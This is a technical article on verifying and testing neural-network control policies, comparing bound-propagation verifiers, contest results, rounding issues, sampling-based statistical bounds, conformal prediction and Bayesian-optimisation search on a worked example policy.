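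Splitting X into smaller pieces tightens the bounds. On [0, 0.5], all three steep units are off, and interval propagation gives the exact range [0, 0.1]. This proves in one step that half of all states satisfy the limit of 1. On the piece [0.70098, 0.70102], the bounds are about [1.080, 1.160], so every state there violates the limit. A verifier can often find a violation sooner by running the policy on a few states in an undecided piece, since one bad state is enough. The tool NNV starts with such a search and uses reachability analysis only if the search finds nothing.

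Splitting helps little on [0.75, 1], even though the policy there is the line 0.2x. Interval propagation gives [−499.85, 500.2]. All three steep units are on and rise together, so their slopes cancel, but interval propagation treats each unit as if it could reach its extreme value independently. The same loss made the ranges of y₁ and y₂ overlap. On any piece of width w to the right of 0.702, the upper bound is too high by 2000w.

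### From intervals to α,β-CROWN

CROWN, which Everett describes, keeps more of the connection between units by bounding the network with linear functions of the state. If a unit is on throughout the piece, its output equals its input, and CROWN carries that exact formula forward. If the unit can switch, CROWN encloses the ReLU between two straight lines. On [0.75, 1], no unit switches, so the slopes cancel and the bounds are exactly [0.15, 0.2].

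For a unit that can switch, any line through zero with a slope α between 0 and 1 stays on or below the ReLU, so the method can choose any α in that range. On the full interval [0, 1], a slope of 0 for the 0.701 unit gives the same upper bound as interval propagation, 598.2. A slope of about 0.299 lowers it to 419.3. The α in α,β-CROWN refers to optimising these slopes, and the β refers to feeding the constraints from earlier splits back into the bounds.

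Even 419.3 is far too high, so the verifier still has to split [0, 1] into pieces. Suppose it must prove the true claim that the example policy never commands more than 1.5. If it keeps halving every undecided piece, it needs 618 pieces with interval bounds and 10 with linear bounds. Of the 618 pieces, 612 lie to the right of x = 0.701, mostly where the policy is a straight line.

Halving the input is practical when there are few inputs, but halving each of five inputs just once already produces 32 boxes. α,β-CROWN can instead split on the units, with one case for on and one for off, much as Marabou does. Swisa and Katz describe how satisfiability solvers also tighten bounds to find units that cannot switch, which therefore need no splitting. The two families have become hard to tell apart as a result.

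Everett describes a way to avoid unnecessary splits when the goal is to find the range of a policy's actions. The verifier first runs the policy on random states and records the interval that the resulting actions span. If the computed bounds for a piece already lie inside that interval, the verifier does not split the piece further, because doing so cannot change the final range. The random states only affect which pieces are split, so the final range is still guaranteed to contain every action the policy can choose in the states being verified.

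### Bounding the probabilities of a random policy

A random policy usually turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function. The probability of action j is e^(y_j) divided by the sum of e^(y_i) over all actions i. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, bound this probability over a region of states. Softmax is not linear, so it does not fit into a MILP. They use MILPs to find the smallest and largest value of each score, L_i and U_i, which takes 2k optimisations for k actions. They then combine these values. Action j is most probable when its own score is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible:

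p_j ≤ e^(U_j) / (e^(U_j) + the sum of e^(L_i) over the other actions i)

The lower bound is the same with L and U swapped. Bacci and Parker's formula has 1 − L_i in place of L_i, which looks like a misprint. If two actions both always scored 0, each would have a probability of 0.5, but the printed formula would give an upper bound of 0.27.

Because this method bounds the scores separately, it ignores how they vary together. With the scores y₁ = x and y₂ = x + 0.1, the probability of action 2 is 0.525 in every state, but the formula gives an interval of 0.289 to 0.750. With two actions, the probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so bounding that difference would give exactly 0.525. Bacci and Parker instead split the region until the interval for every action is narrower than a chosen threshold. To save time, they first sample 1,000 states in each region. If the sampled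 probabilities differ too much, they split the region without running the MILPs.

They tried this on policies with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 ReLUs and used the intervals to bound the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. In one task the policy has to keep a ball bouncing. For the larger set of starting states, an analysis with rectangular regions gave an upper bound of 0.63 on the probability of failure within 20 steps, and one with octagonal regions gave 0. Both bounds are valid, but the 0.63 is a result of the coarse regions and doesn't measure how often the policy fails. On an inverted pendulum, the method took over an hour to show that the probability of failure within six steps was at most 0.057.

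Some people verify a random policy as if it always took its most probable action. This is correct if the deployed controller does so. If the controller draws its actions at random, the proof covers much less than it seems to. In the example with two scores, a verifier can prove that action 2 always has the higher score, but a controller that draws from the probabilities takes action 1 in 47.5% of its decisions. With five actions, the most probable one can have a probability barely above 20%.

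A stronger query can bound the probability of choosing a forbidden action. Under softmax, if the forbidden action's score is always at least m below that of some other action, its probability is below e^(−m). Proving this for m = 13.8 therefore limits the probability to about one in a million per decision, though no finite margin makes it zero.

### What a proof costs today

Finding a violating state is NP-hard even for a single decision. Eliyahu and colleagues point out that verifying t consecutive decisions requires t copies of the network, which raises the worst case from 2^n to 2^(tn) for a network with n units. But they add that small networks are often sufficient, because many policies for computer systems receive a few features that experts designed by hand rather than raw images.

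The 2025 contest that Kaulen and colleagues report shows how far the tools get on networks of this kind. These are the results on five benchmarks related to control:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Other tools that solved all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 5 | 186 | 186 | NeuralSAT, nnenum |
| LinearizeNN, aircraft taxiing | 4 | 60 | 60 | NeuralSAT, nnenum, PyRAT, CORA, SobolBox |
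| cersyve, safety certificates for control tasks | 2 to 6 | 12 | 12 | None |
| TLL Verify Bench, random lattice networks | 2 | 32 | 32 | NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA, SobolBox |
| LSNC-ReLU, stability of a quadrotor | 6 | 80 | 80 | No other entrant |

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs. When researchers first tried to verify these properties, some took days and some never finished. The tools had 116 seconds per problem and found that 139 of the 186 properties hold and 47 do not. SobolBox, which only samples and refines, found 43 of the 47 violations.

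The cersyve problems are hard for their size. Each network has only a few thousand parameters, but it combines the policy with a model of the controlled system, and the property must hold over the entire bounded state space. NeuralSAT solved 10 of the 12 problems and PyRAT solved 8.

Verification tools still leave many problems unsolved on much larger networks. α,β-CROWN solved 129 of 200 problems on image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. A policy that reads camera images would probably be closer to these classifiers than to the ACAS Xu networks.

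In their July 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues compare the cumulative running times of verification tools on policies trained with reinforcement learning. Many of the tools take similar amounts of time on ACAS Xu. Their times differ more on CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) and Dubins rejoin (an aircraft rejoining a formation), where exact solvers are slower than bound propagation, and α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl scale especially well.

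ACAS Xu alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing a tool. But the comparison covers only fully connected ReLU networks with discrete actions, and the properties concern single decisions under sensor noise, so each state set is a small neighbourhood. It does not show how long a proof over the whole operating range would take.

### Rounding in the deployed network

These proofs leave out the rounding in a deployed network, which can break even simple properties. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function that never decreases as its input grows, although its implementation in 32-bit arithmetic sometimes does. A proof that a braking command never decreases as an obstacle gets closer could therefore hold for the mathematical network but not for the one running on the vehicle.

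For an ordinary network, leaving some margin in the proved bound is usually enough to cover rounding error. In the example policy, each steep unit computes 1000x and subtracts about 700. Near x = 0.7, single-precision numbers of that size are about 0.00006 apart, so rounding can shift the command by around 0.0001 at most. The true maximum is 1.1402, so a proved bound of 1.15 still holds after rounding, but a bound of 1.14021 might not.

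A margin does not protect against the networks with hidden behaviour that Szász and colleagues built, because an attacker can make the deployed network's output differ from the mathematical network's by any amount. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic does not help, because the deployed network still rounds. Interval arithmetic can enclose the deployed network's actual output if the verifier knows which order of operations produces the extreme values. But parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and Szász and colleagues know of no verifier that is sound under those conditions. PyRAT's developers state that their tool maintains floating-point soundness, but a user would need to know whether that covers the order of operations on the deployed machine.

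Researchers are approaching the problem in several ways. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* applies general software verifiers to the code that implements a network, so that the proof covers the actual arithmetic. Earlier attempts at this had difficulty with large networks. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) starts from Lipschitz bounds, which limit how fast a network's output can change. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit. For a small policy on an embedded controller, fixing the arithmetic and the order of operations may well be the easiest solution.

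### Wrong verdicts in the contest

Verifiers are also large programs with bugs. Kaulen and colleagues scored the main track of the 2025 contest twice. Under the strict rule, a replayed counterexample had to violate the property outright, while under the lenient rule it could fall short of doing so by up to one millionth. They added the lenient rule because the same counterexample sometimes gave different outputs on different hardware.

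| Tool | Incorrect results, strict rule | Incorrect results, lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

These counts include cases where a tool reported a violation without giving a counterexample. SobolBox, whose "holds" verdicts are admittedly unsound, accounts for most of them. Without SobolBox, the total rises from 7 to 58 when the rule changes.

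The contest included the SoundnessBench problems, in which every property is false. NeuralSAT claimed to have proved 12 of them and CORA 18. Both tools earned points for these false proofs under the strict rule, while the lenient rule added 12 errors for NeuralSAT and 18 for CORA. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in all 50 problems, though its team had proposed the benchmark.

NNV had a similar reversal on the image classifiers. It came first under the strict rule, with 190 proofs out of 200, but its score fell to zero under the lenient rule, which counted 19 of those proofs as wrong. Agreement between two verifiers built on different methods is better evidence than a verdict from one verifier, particularly when the policy comes close to the limit.

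### Timeouts and badly written properties

A timeout means only that the verifier did not finish its search, so it is not evidence that the policy is safe or unsafe. If the verifier was splitting the input into pieces, it may have already proved the property on most of them. If the tool lists those pieces instead of returning only "timeout", the user has a smaller set left to work on.

It is hard to notice when a correct proof proves the wrong statement. Marzari and colleagues give an example in which a robot can go forward, left or right, with scores y₀, y₁ and y₂, and must not go forward when an obstacle is directly ahead. They define Y as the set of unsafe outputs but write it as max(y₁, y₂) > y₀, which describes the safe outputs. A verifier using this formula would report a violation if the policy ever turned away from the obstacle, and no violation if it always drove straight at it.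 The unsafe set should be y₀ ≥ max(y₁, y₂).

A user can easily make the same mistake with ACAS Xu and forbid the wrong action by forgetting that the system chooses the action with the lowest score. The state set can be wrong too. If its constraints contradict each other, it contains no states, so every property holds. If the network takes inputs scaled to between −1 and 1 and the user enters values in metres, the proof covers states that the policy will never receive.

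A few test runs catch most of these errors. The user can draw some states from X to confirm that it isn't empty and that the states look realistic. They can also check that the property flags a clearly unsafe output and accepts a clearly safe one. Trying to prove a false property, such as a limit below a command the policy is known to give, should produce a counterexample.

### Proof certificates and replayed counterexamples

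Given the discrepancies in the contest, a user who replays a reported violation should use the deployed hardware. Kaulen and colleagues suggest looking for counterexamples that violate the property on several hardware platforms.

When a verifier returns "holds", it normally gives no evidence that can be checked. With a proof certificate, the verifier would record how it divided the problem and why each case is impossible, and a much simpler program would check the record. For the example policy, one case has the 0.700 unit off and the 0.702 unit on. The first condition requires x ≤ 0.700 and the second requires x ≥ 0.702, which together imply 0.702 ≤ 0.700. The checker only has to combine the two inequalities and confirm that the result is false. It can do this in exact arithmetic, without any information about how the verifier chose its splits.

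Research on generating such proof certificates is growing, and Kaulen and colleagues name requiring them in the contest as a longer-term goal. A certificate can become very long because it needs an entry for every case the verifier closed. Certificates would have exposed the false proofs on SoundnessBench, but they would not detect a badly written property. They also would not cover the rounding in the deployed network unless they modeled the machine's arithmetic.

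## Random sampling of states

Random sampling tests the deployed policy, including the rounding in its arithmetic, and works with any activation function. The tester chooses a probability distribution over states, draws n states from it, runs the policy on each one and records the actions. The tester can then report the share of drawn states in which the policy broke the property being tested, and the smallest and largest actions recorded.

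If a stochastic policy's action probabilities are visible, the tester should record them instead of drawing actions. Suppose a forbidden action has a probability of one in a million in every state. A test that draws 10,000 actions will miss it 99% of the time, while recording the probabilities reveals it in the first state tested.

### Where the states come from

A uniform draw gives equal volumes of a box equal weight, so the share of violations estimates the fraction of the box's volume that violates the property. The box usually contains combinations of inputs that never occur in practice. "Uniform" also depends on how the tester measures the inputs. Drawing x² uniformly instead of x would raise the example policy's violation rate from 0.028% to 0.039%, because more draws would land at large values of x.

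States logged while an earlier controller or a human operator was in charge are more realistic. But testing on them measures only how often the new policy would break the property in situations its predecessor encountered. The new policy may lead the system to different states because, as Marzari and colleagues point out, a policy shapes the distribution of states it encounters.

The tester draws on-policy states by letting the policy control the real system or a simulator. Mazouni and colleagues describe one such method, deep statistical model checking, in which the policy chooses the actions in an executable model of the task. The policy can be a black box, but somebody has to write the model.

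For the example policy, the three sources could give very different answers:

| States drawn from | What the share of violations estimates | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| The whole box, uniformly | The violating share of the box | 0.028% |
| The log of an older controller that kept x below 0.5 | Violations where the older controller went | 0 |
| The policy's own runs, if they spread x evenly from 0.69 to 0.71 | Violations in use | 1.4% |

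The formulas below also need independent draws, and consecutive states of one run are not independent. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), a procedure for testing black-box policies, therefore counts each episode as one draw and resets the simulator each time with a new starting state and new noise. A log of 50 episodes with 200 decisions each contains 10,000 states, but it may be little more informative than 50 independent draws.

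### What a count of violations supports

If the true violation rate is p, the probability of seeing no violation in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. When a test finds no violations, the 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this probability equals 5%, or 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Any higher rate would have produced at least one violation in more than 95% of such tests. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n.

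| Rate to rule out | Draws without a violation, 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

In the discrete version of the example policy, 1,000 uniform draws have about a 76% chance of missing action B. The tester would then report that the policy takes B in at most 0.3% of states, which is true but ten times the actual rate. With 10,000 draws, the chance of missing B falls to about 6%, and the bound after a miss is 0.03%, just above the true 0.028%. About 10,700 draws give a 95% chance of seeing B at least once. If a tester drew that many and still saw no B, the reported bound would be false because it would be slightly below the true rate. A 95% confidence level allows for such an error in up to 5% of tests.

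When the sample contains k violations, the exact 95% upper bound is the violation rate at which the binomial probability of k or fewer violations is 5%. The two-sided 95% interval, known as the Clopper-Pearson interval, uses 2.5% at each end. If 10,000 draws from the example policy include three violations, the estimated rate is 0.03% and the interval runs from about 0.006% to 0.088%. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the rate takes about 100 violations, or 357,000 draws.

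The usual textbook formula, the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, is unsuitable for rare violations. If the test finds no violations, the formula gives an interval from zero to zero, as if the test had proved the policy safe.

GS and colleagues used the exact bound to accept or reject policies on simulated robot tasks. An episode counted as a failure if the agent didn't complete the task or exceeded its safety budget, and a policy passed if the upper bound on its failure rate was at most 5%. One policy for driving a car failed in 460 of 10,000 episodes. Its observed rate of 4.6% was under the limit, but the upper bound was 5.1%, so they rejected it.

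Hoeffding's inequality also gives a bound on the average reward, assuming only that the values lie in a known range. One policy averaged 26.45, but its lower bound was −273.54 because the inequality uses the width of the possible range rather than the spread in the sample. Counting violations gives far more useful bounds from the same 10,000 episodes.

Testing many policies or conditions makes it more likely that at least one bound is wrong. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error probability by the number of tests. With 1,000 draws per policy and no failures, the upper bound on each policy's failure rate is 0.30% when one policy is tested and 0.78% when 120 are tested.

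A tester who repairs a policy after seeing its failures needs to sample new states for the next test. The old states are no longer an independent sample, because the tester used them to guide the repair.

### The largest action in the sample

When the action is continuous, the tester may want to know how large the commands get without having a specific limit in mind. In the 1940s, the statistician Samuel Wilks showed how to get a guarantee from the largest value in a sample without knowing the distribution the sample came from.

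A single random draw misses the 5% of states with the largest actions with probability 0.95, so n independent draws all miss them with probability 0.95ⁿ. This probability first falls below 5% at n = 59, where it is 4.8%. If at least one draw lands in this group, at most 5% of states can have an action above the largest one seen. After 59 draws, the tester can therefore claim this bound with 95% confidence.

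The number is the same as in the first row of the table above because the calculation is the same, but here the tester can use the sample to set the limit.

The smallest and largest of 93 random draws enclose at least 95% of the actions with 95% confidence. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) uses the smallest and largest sampled outputs in this way to estimate a network's output range. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* recommends 100 runs, which raises the coverage to 95.3%, and notes that the remaining outputs may exceed the technical limit.

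For the example policy, 59 uniformly drawn states have a 90% chance of producing no command above 0.2, although the true maximum is 1.1402. The guarantee is still correct, since fewer than 5% of states produce a command above the largest one in the sample, but it does not limit how much larger those commands can be.

The largest value also changes from one sample to the next. By symmetry, the largest value in a second set of 59 draws has an even chance of exceeding the largest in the first. In a simulation in *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013), the first sample's largest value was fairly high, but 234 of 1,000 further samples still exceeded it. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) explains that a lower-ranked value varies less but needs more draws. For example, the second-largest action in 93 draws gives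 the same one-sided guarantee as the largest in 59.

### Cost, and the trouble with worst cases

None of these formulas depends on the network's size or its number of inputs. Seeing an action that occurs in 0.028% of states takes about 10,700 draws whether the policy has one input or a thousand. A larger network takes longer to run on each state, but the difference is small compared with the time verification takes. Running a network of a few thousand neurons 10,700 times takes seconds, whereas Sherlock took hours to bound one with 3,822 neurons.

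This advantage disappears if the tester wants to show that the policy never takes a particular action. The violating region can be arbitrarily small, and no number of draws without a violation brings the upper bound to zero. The region can also be much smaller when there are more inputs. A spike as wide as the one in the example policy covers 0.2% of the range of one input. If a violation required five inputs to lie in such narrow ranges at once, the violating region would fill about 3 parts in 10¹⁴ of the box. At a million draws per second, the tester would need about three years for a 95% chance of hitting it.

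If the policy's slope has a known limit, testing enough points can prove a bound on its output. The example policy's slope never exceeds 1000.2, so testing about 10,000 evenly spaced states determines its maximum output to within 0.05. But the tester needs the policy's weights to calculate the slope limit, and an equally fine grid over five inputs would have about 10²⁰ points.

In *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error*, Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026) compared random draws with a directed search for the largest error in simulated optical processors that solve physics problems. The 32 inputs they varied were manufacturing tolerances rather than states. In each of the 120 models, the search found an error 1.06 to 2.71 times the largest from 1,000 uniform draws. Even with 100,000 draws on four of the models, the largest error was only 47% to 68% of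 the one the search had found.

Sampling only the corners of the box did better. With the same budget as the search, it found an error within 10% of the one the search found in 8 of 24 models. Corner sampling suits a system whose errors grow towards the edges of its tolerances, but the example policy's corners are x = 0 and x = 1, far from the spike.

Another method extrapolates from the largest values in the sample. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) starts with sampled bounds that cover a chosen fraction of the inputs, then uses extreme value theory to extend them to the whole set. This theory describes how the largest values of a sample behave if the tail of the distribution is regular enough. For the example policy, 200 uniform draws have a 69% chance of containing no command above 0.2. A curve fitted to such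 a sample would end near 0.2, because the commands drawn would look uniform up to that point. Roy and colleagues had this problem on two of their four tasks, where the fitted curve ended below an error that the search had reached.

### Conformal prediction

A single limit for the whole state set is often too loose to be useful. A steering command of 20 degrees, for example, may be normal in a tight bend but alarming on a straight road. Conformal prediction can give a limit that varies with the state. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys its use in control.

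The tester first needs a score that measures how unusual an action is. One choice is the distance between the policy's action and the action of a simple reference controller in the same state. The tester then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw K calibration states and compute their scores.
2. Choose a permitted failure probability ε and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the score with rank (K + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call it C.

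For a new state from the same distribution, the score is at most C with probability at least 1 − ε. With 999 calibration states and ε = 0.01, C is the 990th smallest score. If C is 2 degrees, there is at least a 99% probability that the policy will steer within 2 degrees of the reference.

The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to take any of the K + 1 places among all the scores, so it has a probability of at least 1 − ε of landing in one of the lowest (K + 1)(1 − ε) places. The proof doesn't require the policy or the reference to be good, though a poor reference makes C larger.

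This argument works only if the scores are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. Successive states of one run generally don't, and neither do calibration states from a simulator combined with a new state from the road.

With ε = 0.05, 19 calibration states are enough, and C is then the largest of their scores. This method needs fewer states than the 59 draws above, but its guarantee is weaker because the 95% is an average over all the calibration samples the tester could draw. In 38% of samples of 19, more than 5% of new states will score above C. With 59 draws, this happens in fewer than 5% of samples.

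Lindemann and colleagues also give corrections that guarantee a chosen coverage with a chosen confidence. The simplest uses Hoeffding's inequality instead of the exact calculation, so it needs more than 600 draws for 95% coverage with 95% confidence.

In one of their examples, a network predicts a robot's position ten steps ahead, and the score is negative when the prediction lies inside a specified region. They aimed for 95% coverage and repeated the experiment 500 times for each sample size. Coverage was about 96% with 100, 500 and 1,000 calibration states, while the average bound tightened from −0.51 to −0.81 as the sample grew.

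Conformal prediction shares the main weakness of the other sampled bounds. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024), which evaluates learned robot policies, criticizes it for bounding a quantile and ignoring the tail beyond it. If the reference for the example policy is 0.2x, the score is zero everywhere outside the spike. With 999 uniform draws, about two land in the spike, so the 990th smallest score will almost certainly be zero. The tester would correctly conclude that the next command equals 0.2x with a probability of at least 99%, but this bound does not reveal the spike.

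### Drawing rare actions more often

A tester who suspects where violations occur can use importance sampling, which means drawing more states from those regions and correcting for it afterwards. If the original distribution has density p(x) and the tester draws from a density g(x), each violation gets the weight p(x)/g(x). The average of these weights over all draws, counting draws without a violation as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the violation rate under p, provided that g(x) is positive at every violating state where p(x) is positive.

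A tester of the example policy could take half of the draws from [0.69, 0.71] and half from the whole interval. States in the narrow range would then be 25.5 times as likely to be drawn as before, so the tester would weight each violation there by 1/25.5. In 1,000 draws, the tester could expect about seven violations instead of 0.28. The standard error of the estimated violation rate would fall from 189% of the true rate to 37%.

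If the tester had concentrated on [0.2, 0.3] instead, the spike would have received half as many draws as under uniform sampling, and the probability of missing it in 1,000 draws would have risen from 76% to 87%. If every draw had come from [0.2, 0.3], the estimate and its estimated standard error would always have been zero.

Importance sampling can also fail when the tester knows about only one of several violating regions. The estimate looks stable until a rare draw from another region gets a huge weight. Long runs make this worse because the weights of the steps multiply. If each of 100 steps has a weight between 0.9 and 1.1, the weight of the whole run can range from about 0.00003 to 14,000.

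Multilevel splitting estimates the violation rate without a guess about where the violations are. The tester sets a series of rising thresholds on a score for how close a state is to a violation, and estimates the probability of passing each threshold from the states that passed the one before. At each level, the method discards the states below the threshold, copies the rest and shifts the copies at random while keeping them above it. The product of these probabilities estimates the violation rate. A rate of one in a million, for example, can be split into six steps with a probability of one in ten each, and each step needs hundreds or thousands of draws instead of millions.

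For the example policy, the command exceeds 0.2 in 0.188% of states and exceeds 1 in 14.9% of those. Multiplying the two percentages gives the correct rate of 0.028%. However, the method can return an estimate of zero if it fails to find states where the command exceeds 0.2. A starting sample of 100 states has an 82% chance of containing none in the spike. As the threshold rises from 0.1, the remaining states cluster near x = 1, where the ramp is highest, and small random shifts are unlikely to move a state from there into the spike.

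Splitting works better when states become gradually more dangerous before a violation, as when a car drifts towards the edge of its lane. Repeating it with new starting samples gives some protection, since widely different estimates are a warning. But the estimates can agree and be wrong if every repetition misses the same region. Marzari and colleagues still list the probabilities of rare events over long runs among the open problems in verifying policies.

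### When deployment states differ from the sample

The main objection to all these bounds is that they hold only for the distribution the tester sampled from. A small shift from that distribution can matter a great deal. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) tested learned agents on a common benchmark task and found that they made poor decisions in states that differed only slightly from on-policy states and had not been selected to cause failures.

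If the tester knows the deployment distribution, reweighting the states already sampled can correct for the difference between the two distributions. Lindemann and colleagues describe a weighted form of conformal prediction for this case. It assumes that only the distribution of inputs changes, not the relation between input and output. A fixed, deterministic policy meets that condition because it always chooses the same action in a given state.

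Reweighting cannot make up for missing data, though. Of 10,000 uniform draws from [0, 1], only about 200 fall between 0.69 and 0.71. If deployment states are spread evenly over that range, only those 200 are relevant. If none of them shows a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 1.5%, instead of the 0.03% that 10,000 relevant draws would give.

Often, the tester knows only that the distribution of sampled states is similar to the distribution of states in use. If the probabilities they give to any set of states differ by at most 0.02, the violation rate in use can exceed the sampled rate by at most two percentage points, so a bound of 0.03% becomes 2.03%. The tester has to justify the 0.02 from outside knowledge. Robust conformal prediction similarly allows for a shift between distributions by using a higher-ranked score as its bound. Lindemann and colleagues note that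 this bound can become infinite if the assumed shift is large.

Testing a policy under altered conditions shows which changes affect how often it fails. GS and colleagues added noise to their policies' sensor readings and actions, running 10,000 episodes at each setting. On one navigation task, their most reliable policy failed in 2.87% of episodes without noise and 2.96% with 10% noise on its actions. When they also added 10% noise to the sensor readings, it failed in 68% of episodes with Gaussian noise and 48% with uniform noise.

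GS and colleagues use the noise settings that pass to define a region in which the policy may operate. The statistical guarantee covers only the settings they tested. Applying it to the settings in between requires assuming that the failure rate changes smoothly.

With adaptive conformal prediction, the tester can adjust the bound after deployment. Whenever a new score exceeds the bound, the tester lowers the permitted failure probability, which widens the bound. When a score stays within the bound, the tester narrows it slightly. With a target miss rate of 5%, 19 scores within the bound offset one miss. Over a long period, the share of misses approaches 5% even if the distribution keeps changing. But the bound widens only after a miss, so this method is of little use where a single violation could cause an accident.

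## Bayesian optimisation and other directed search

A directed search uses the results so far to choose where to test next. With random sampling, the next draw is as likely to fall near x = 0 as near x = 1, even if the first hundred states suggest that the policy's command grows with x. Like random sampling, a directed search runs the actual policy, so any violation it finds is real.

Bayesian optimisation is a common form of directed search when each test takes a long time to run. It fits a quick-to-evaluate statistical model, called a surrogate, to the results of earlier tests and uses it to choose the next one. *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization* (Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) was one of the early papers to apply the method to controllers trained with reinforcement learning.

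### Turning the property into a number

A pass-or-fail result gives a search little guidance, because most tests pass and a pass doesn't show how close the policy came to failing. Ghosh and colleagues instead use a number that falls as the policy gets closer to violating the property, and they count zero or less as a violation. For the limit of 1 on the example policy, the number can be the margin g(x) = 1 − u(x), which is 0.8 at x = 1 and −0.1402 at x = 0.701.

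If a property has several parts, "and" becomes the minimum of their numbers, "or" becomes the maximum, and "not" flips the sign. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a quadcopter that must stay below 3 metres when its battery is under 30%. This property holds if the battery level b is above 0.3 or the height h is below 3, so its number is max(b − 0.3, 3 − h). At 4 metres with 20% battery, the number is max(−0.1, −1) = −0.1, which is a violation.

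Turning a safety property into a numerical score is easy to get wrong. In *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization*, Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta search for failures in order to correct a trained policy. One example requires that a lunar lander's angle not fall below −0.5 when the lander is less than 5 metres up. They add (height − 5) and (angle + 0.5) and treat a negative sum as a violation. But a perfectly level lander at 1 metre scores −4 + 0.5 = −3.5, although it satisfies the property. The maximum of the two terms would be negative only when both conditions for a violation are met. Normalising the variables first, as they do, doesn't remove the problem. It is safer to use the score only to guide the search and to check every reported failure against the original property.

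For a discrete policy, the number that guides the search should be the score of the best permitted action minus the score of the forbidden one, because this difference changes gradually with the state. If the tester can see only the chosen action, the number has just two values and doesn't show when a violation is near.

### The loop

For a question about single decisions, a test is one run of the network on one state. Most published studies instead search over the settings of a whole simulated run, such as the starting position or the power of an engine, and compute the number from everything that happens in the run. Their results therefore describe the policy together with its environment. The loop is the same in both cases:

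1. Run a few tests, usually at random, and compute the number for each.
2. Fit a surrogate to the results.
3. Use the surrogate to choose the most promising next test.
4. Run the real policy or simulation there and compute the number.
5. Add the result, refit the surrogate and return to step 3, until a violation turns up or the budget runs out.

The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process. It treats the unknown values of g as random variables with a joint Gaussian distribution, and gives a mean m(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every untested state. A function called the kernel determines how strongly the values at two states are correlated. A popular choice is the squared exponential kernel, exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)), where ℓ is the length scale. States much closer together than ℓ should have nearly the same value, and testing one state barely changes the predictions for states several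 length scales away.

The rule that picks the next test is the acquisition function. Ghosh and colleagues use the lower confidence bound and test the state that minimises

m(x) − √β · σ(x).

A state can have a low bound because the surrogate predicts a low value there or because its prediction is very uncertain. A larger β sends more tests to states where the prediction is uncertain.

Suppose that the surrogate for the example policy starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 everywhere, with ℓ = 0.2 and √β = 2. The first test, at x = 0.71, gives g = 0.858. If ρ is the correlation between a state and x = 0.71, the new mean is 0.858ρ and the new standard deviation is √(1 − ρ²):

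| State | Predicted g | Standard deviation | Lower confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| x = 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.80 | −1.07 |
| x = 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −2.00 |

The next test is at x = 0, the state farthest from the first one.

Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta use a different acquisition function, expected improvement, which is the average amount by which the next result would fall below the lowest so far, counting a result that is no lower as zero.

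### A spike that the surrogate does not predict

On the example policy, this search would probably miss the spike, although this is reasoning from the formulas and not a measured result. The spike covers 0.2% of the states, so a dozen tests spread over [0, 1] will almost certainly all land on the line 0.2x. The surrogate fits that line closely, and its standard deviation becomes small everywhere. The lowest bound is then at x = 1, where the search finds g = 0.8 and stops improving.

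These results do not direct the search towards points near 0.701. After the single test at x = 0.71, the surrogate above already predicts g(0.701) = 0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.045. The true value is −0.1402, 22 standard deviations lower.

A length scale of 0.001 would keep the surrogate's uncertainty high between tests, so the search would spread its tests almost evenly. If it kept halving the gaps, it would need at most 513 tests to reach x = 359/512, inside the spike, where the command is 0.97. A few more tests nearby would find a violation. Random sampling needs about 3,570 draws on average, so even this search would need far fewer tests. But the tester would have to choose the short length scale without evidence for it. Software often picks the length scale that best explains the results so far, and when those results lie on a straight line, it tends to pick a long one. With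 five inputs, the same spacing would take more than 3.5 × 10¹³ tests.

Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024) make a similar criticism in general terms in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*. They write that users often choose the assumptions behind a Gaussian process to make the computation easier, without knowledge of the system, and that bad choices can keep the search from converging.

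### When the search is worth its overhead

Bayesian optimisation reduces the number of tests, but choosing each test takes time. Fitting a Gaussian process by the standard method takes time proportional to the cube of the number of tests, and minimising the acquisition function is a separate optimisation problem.

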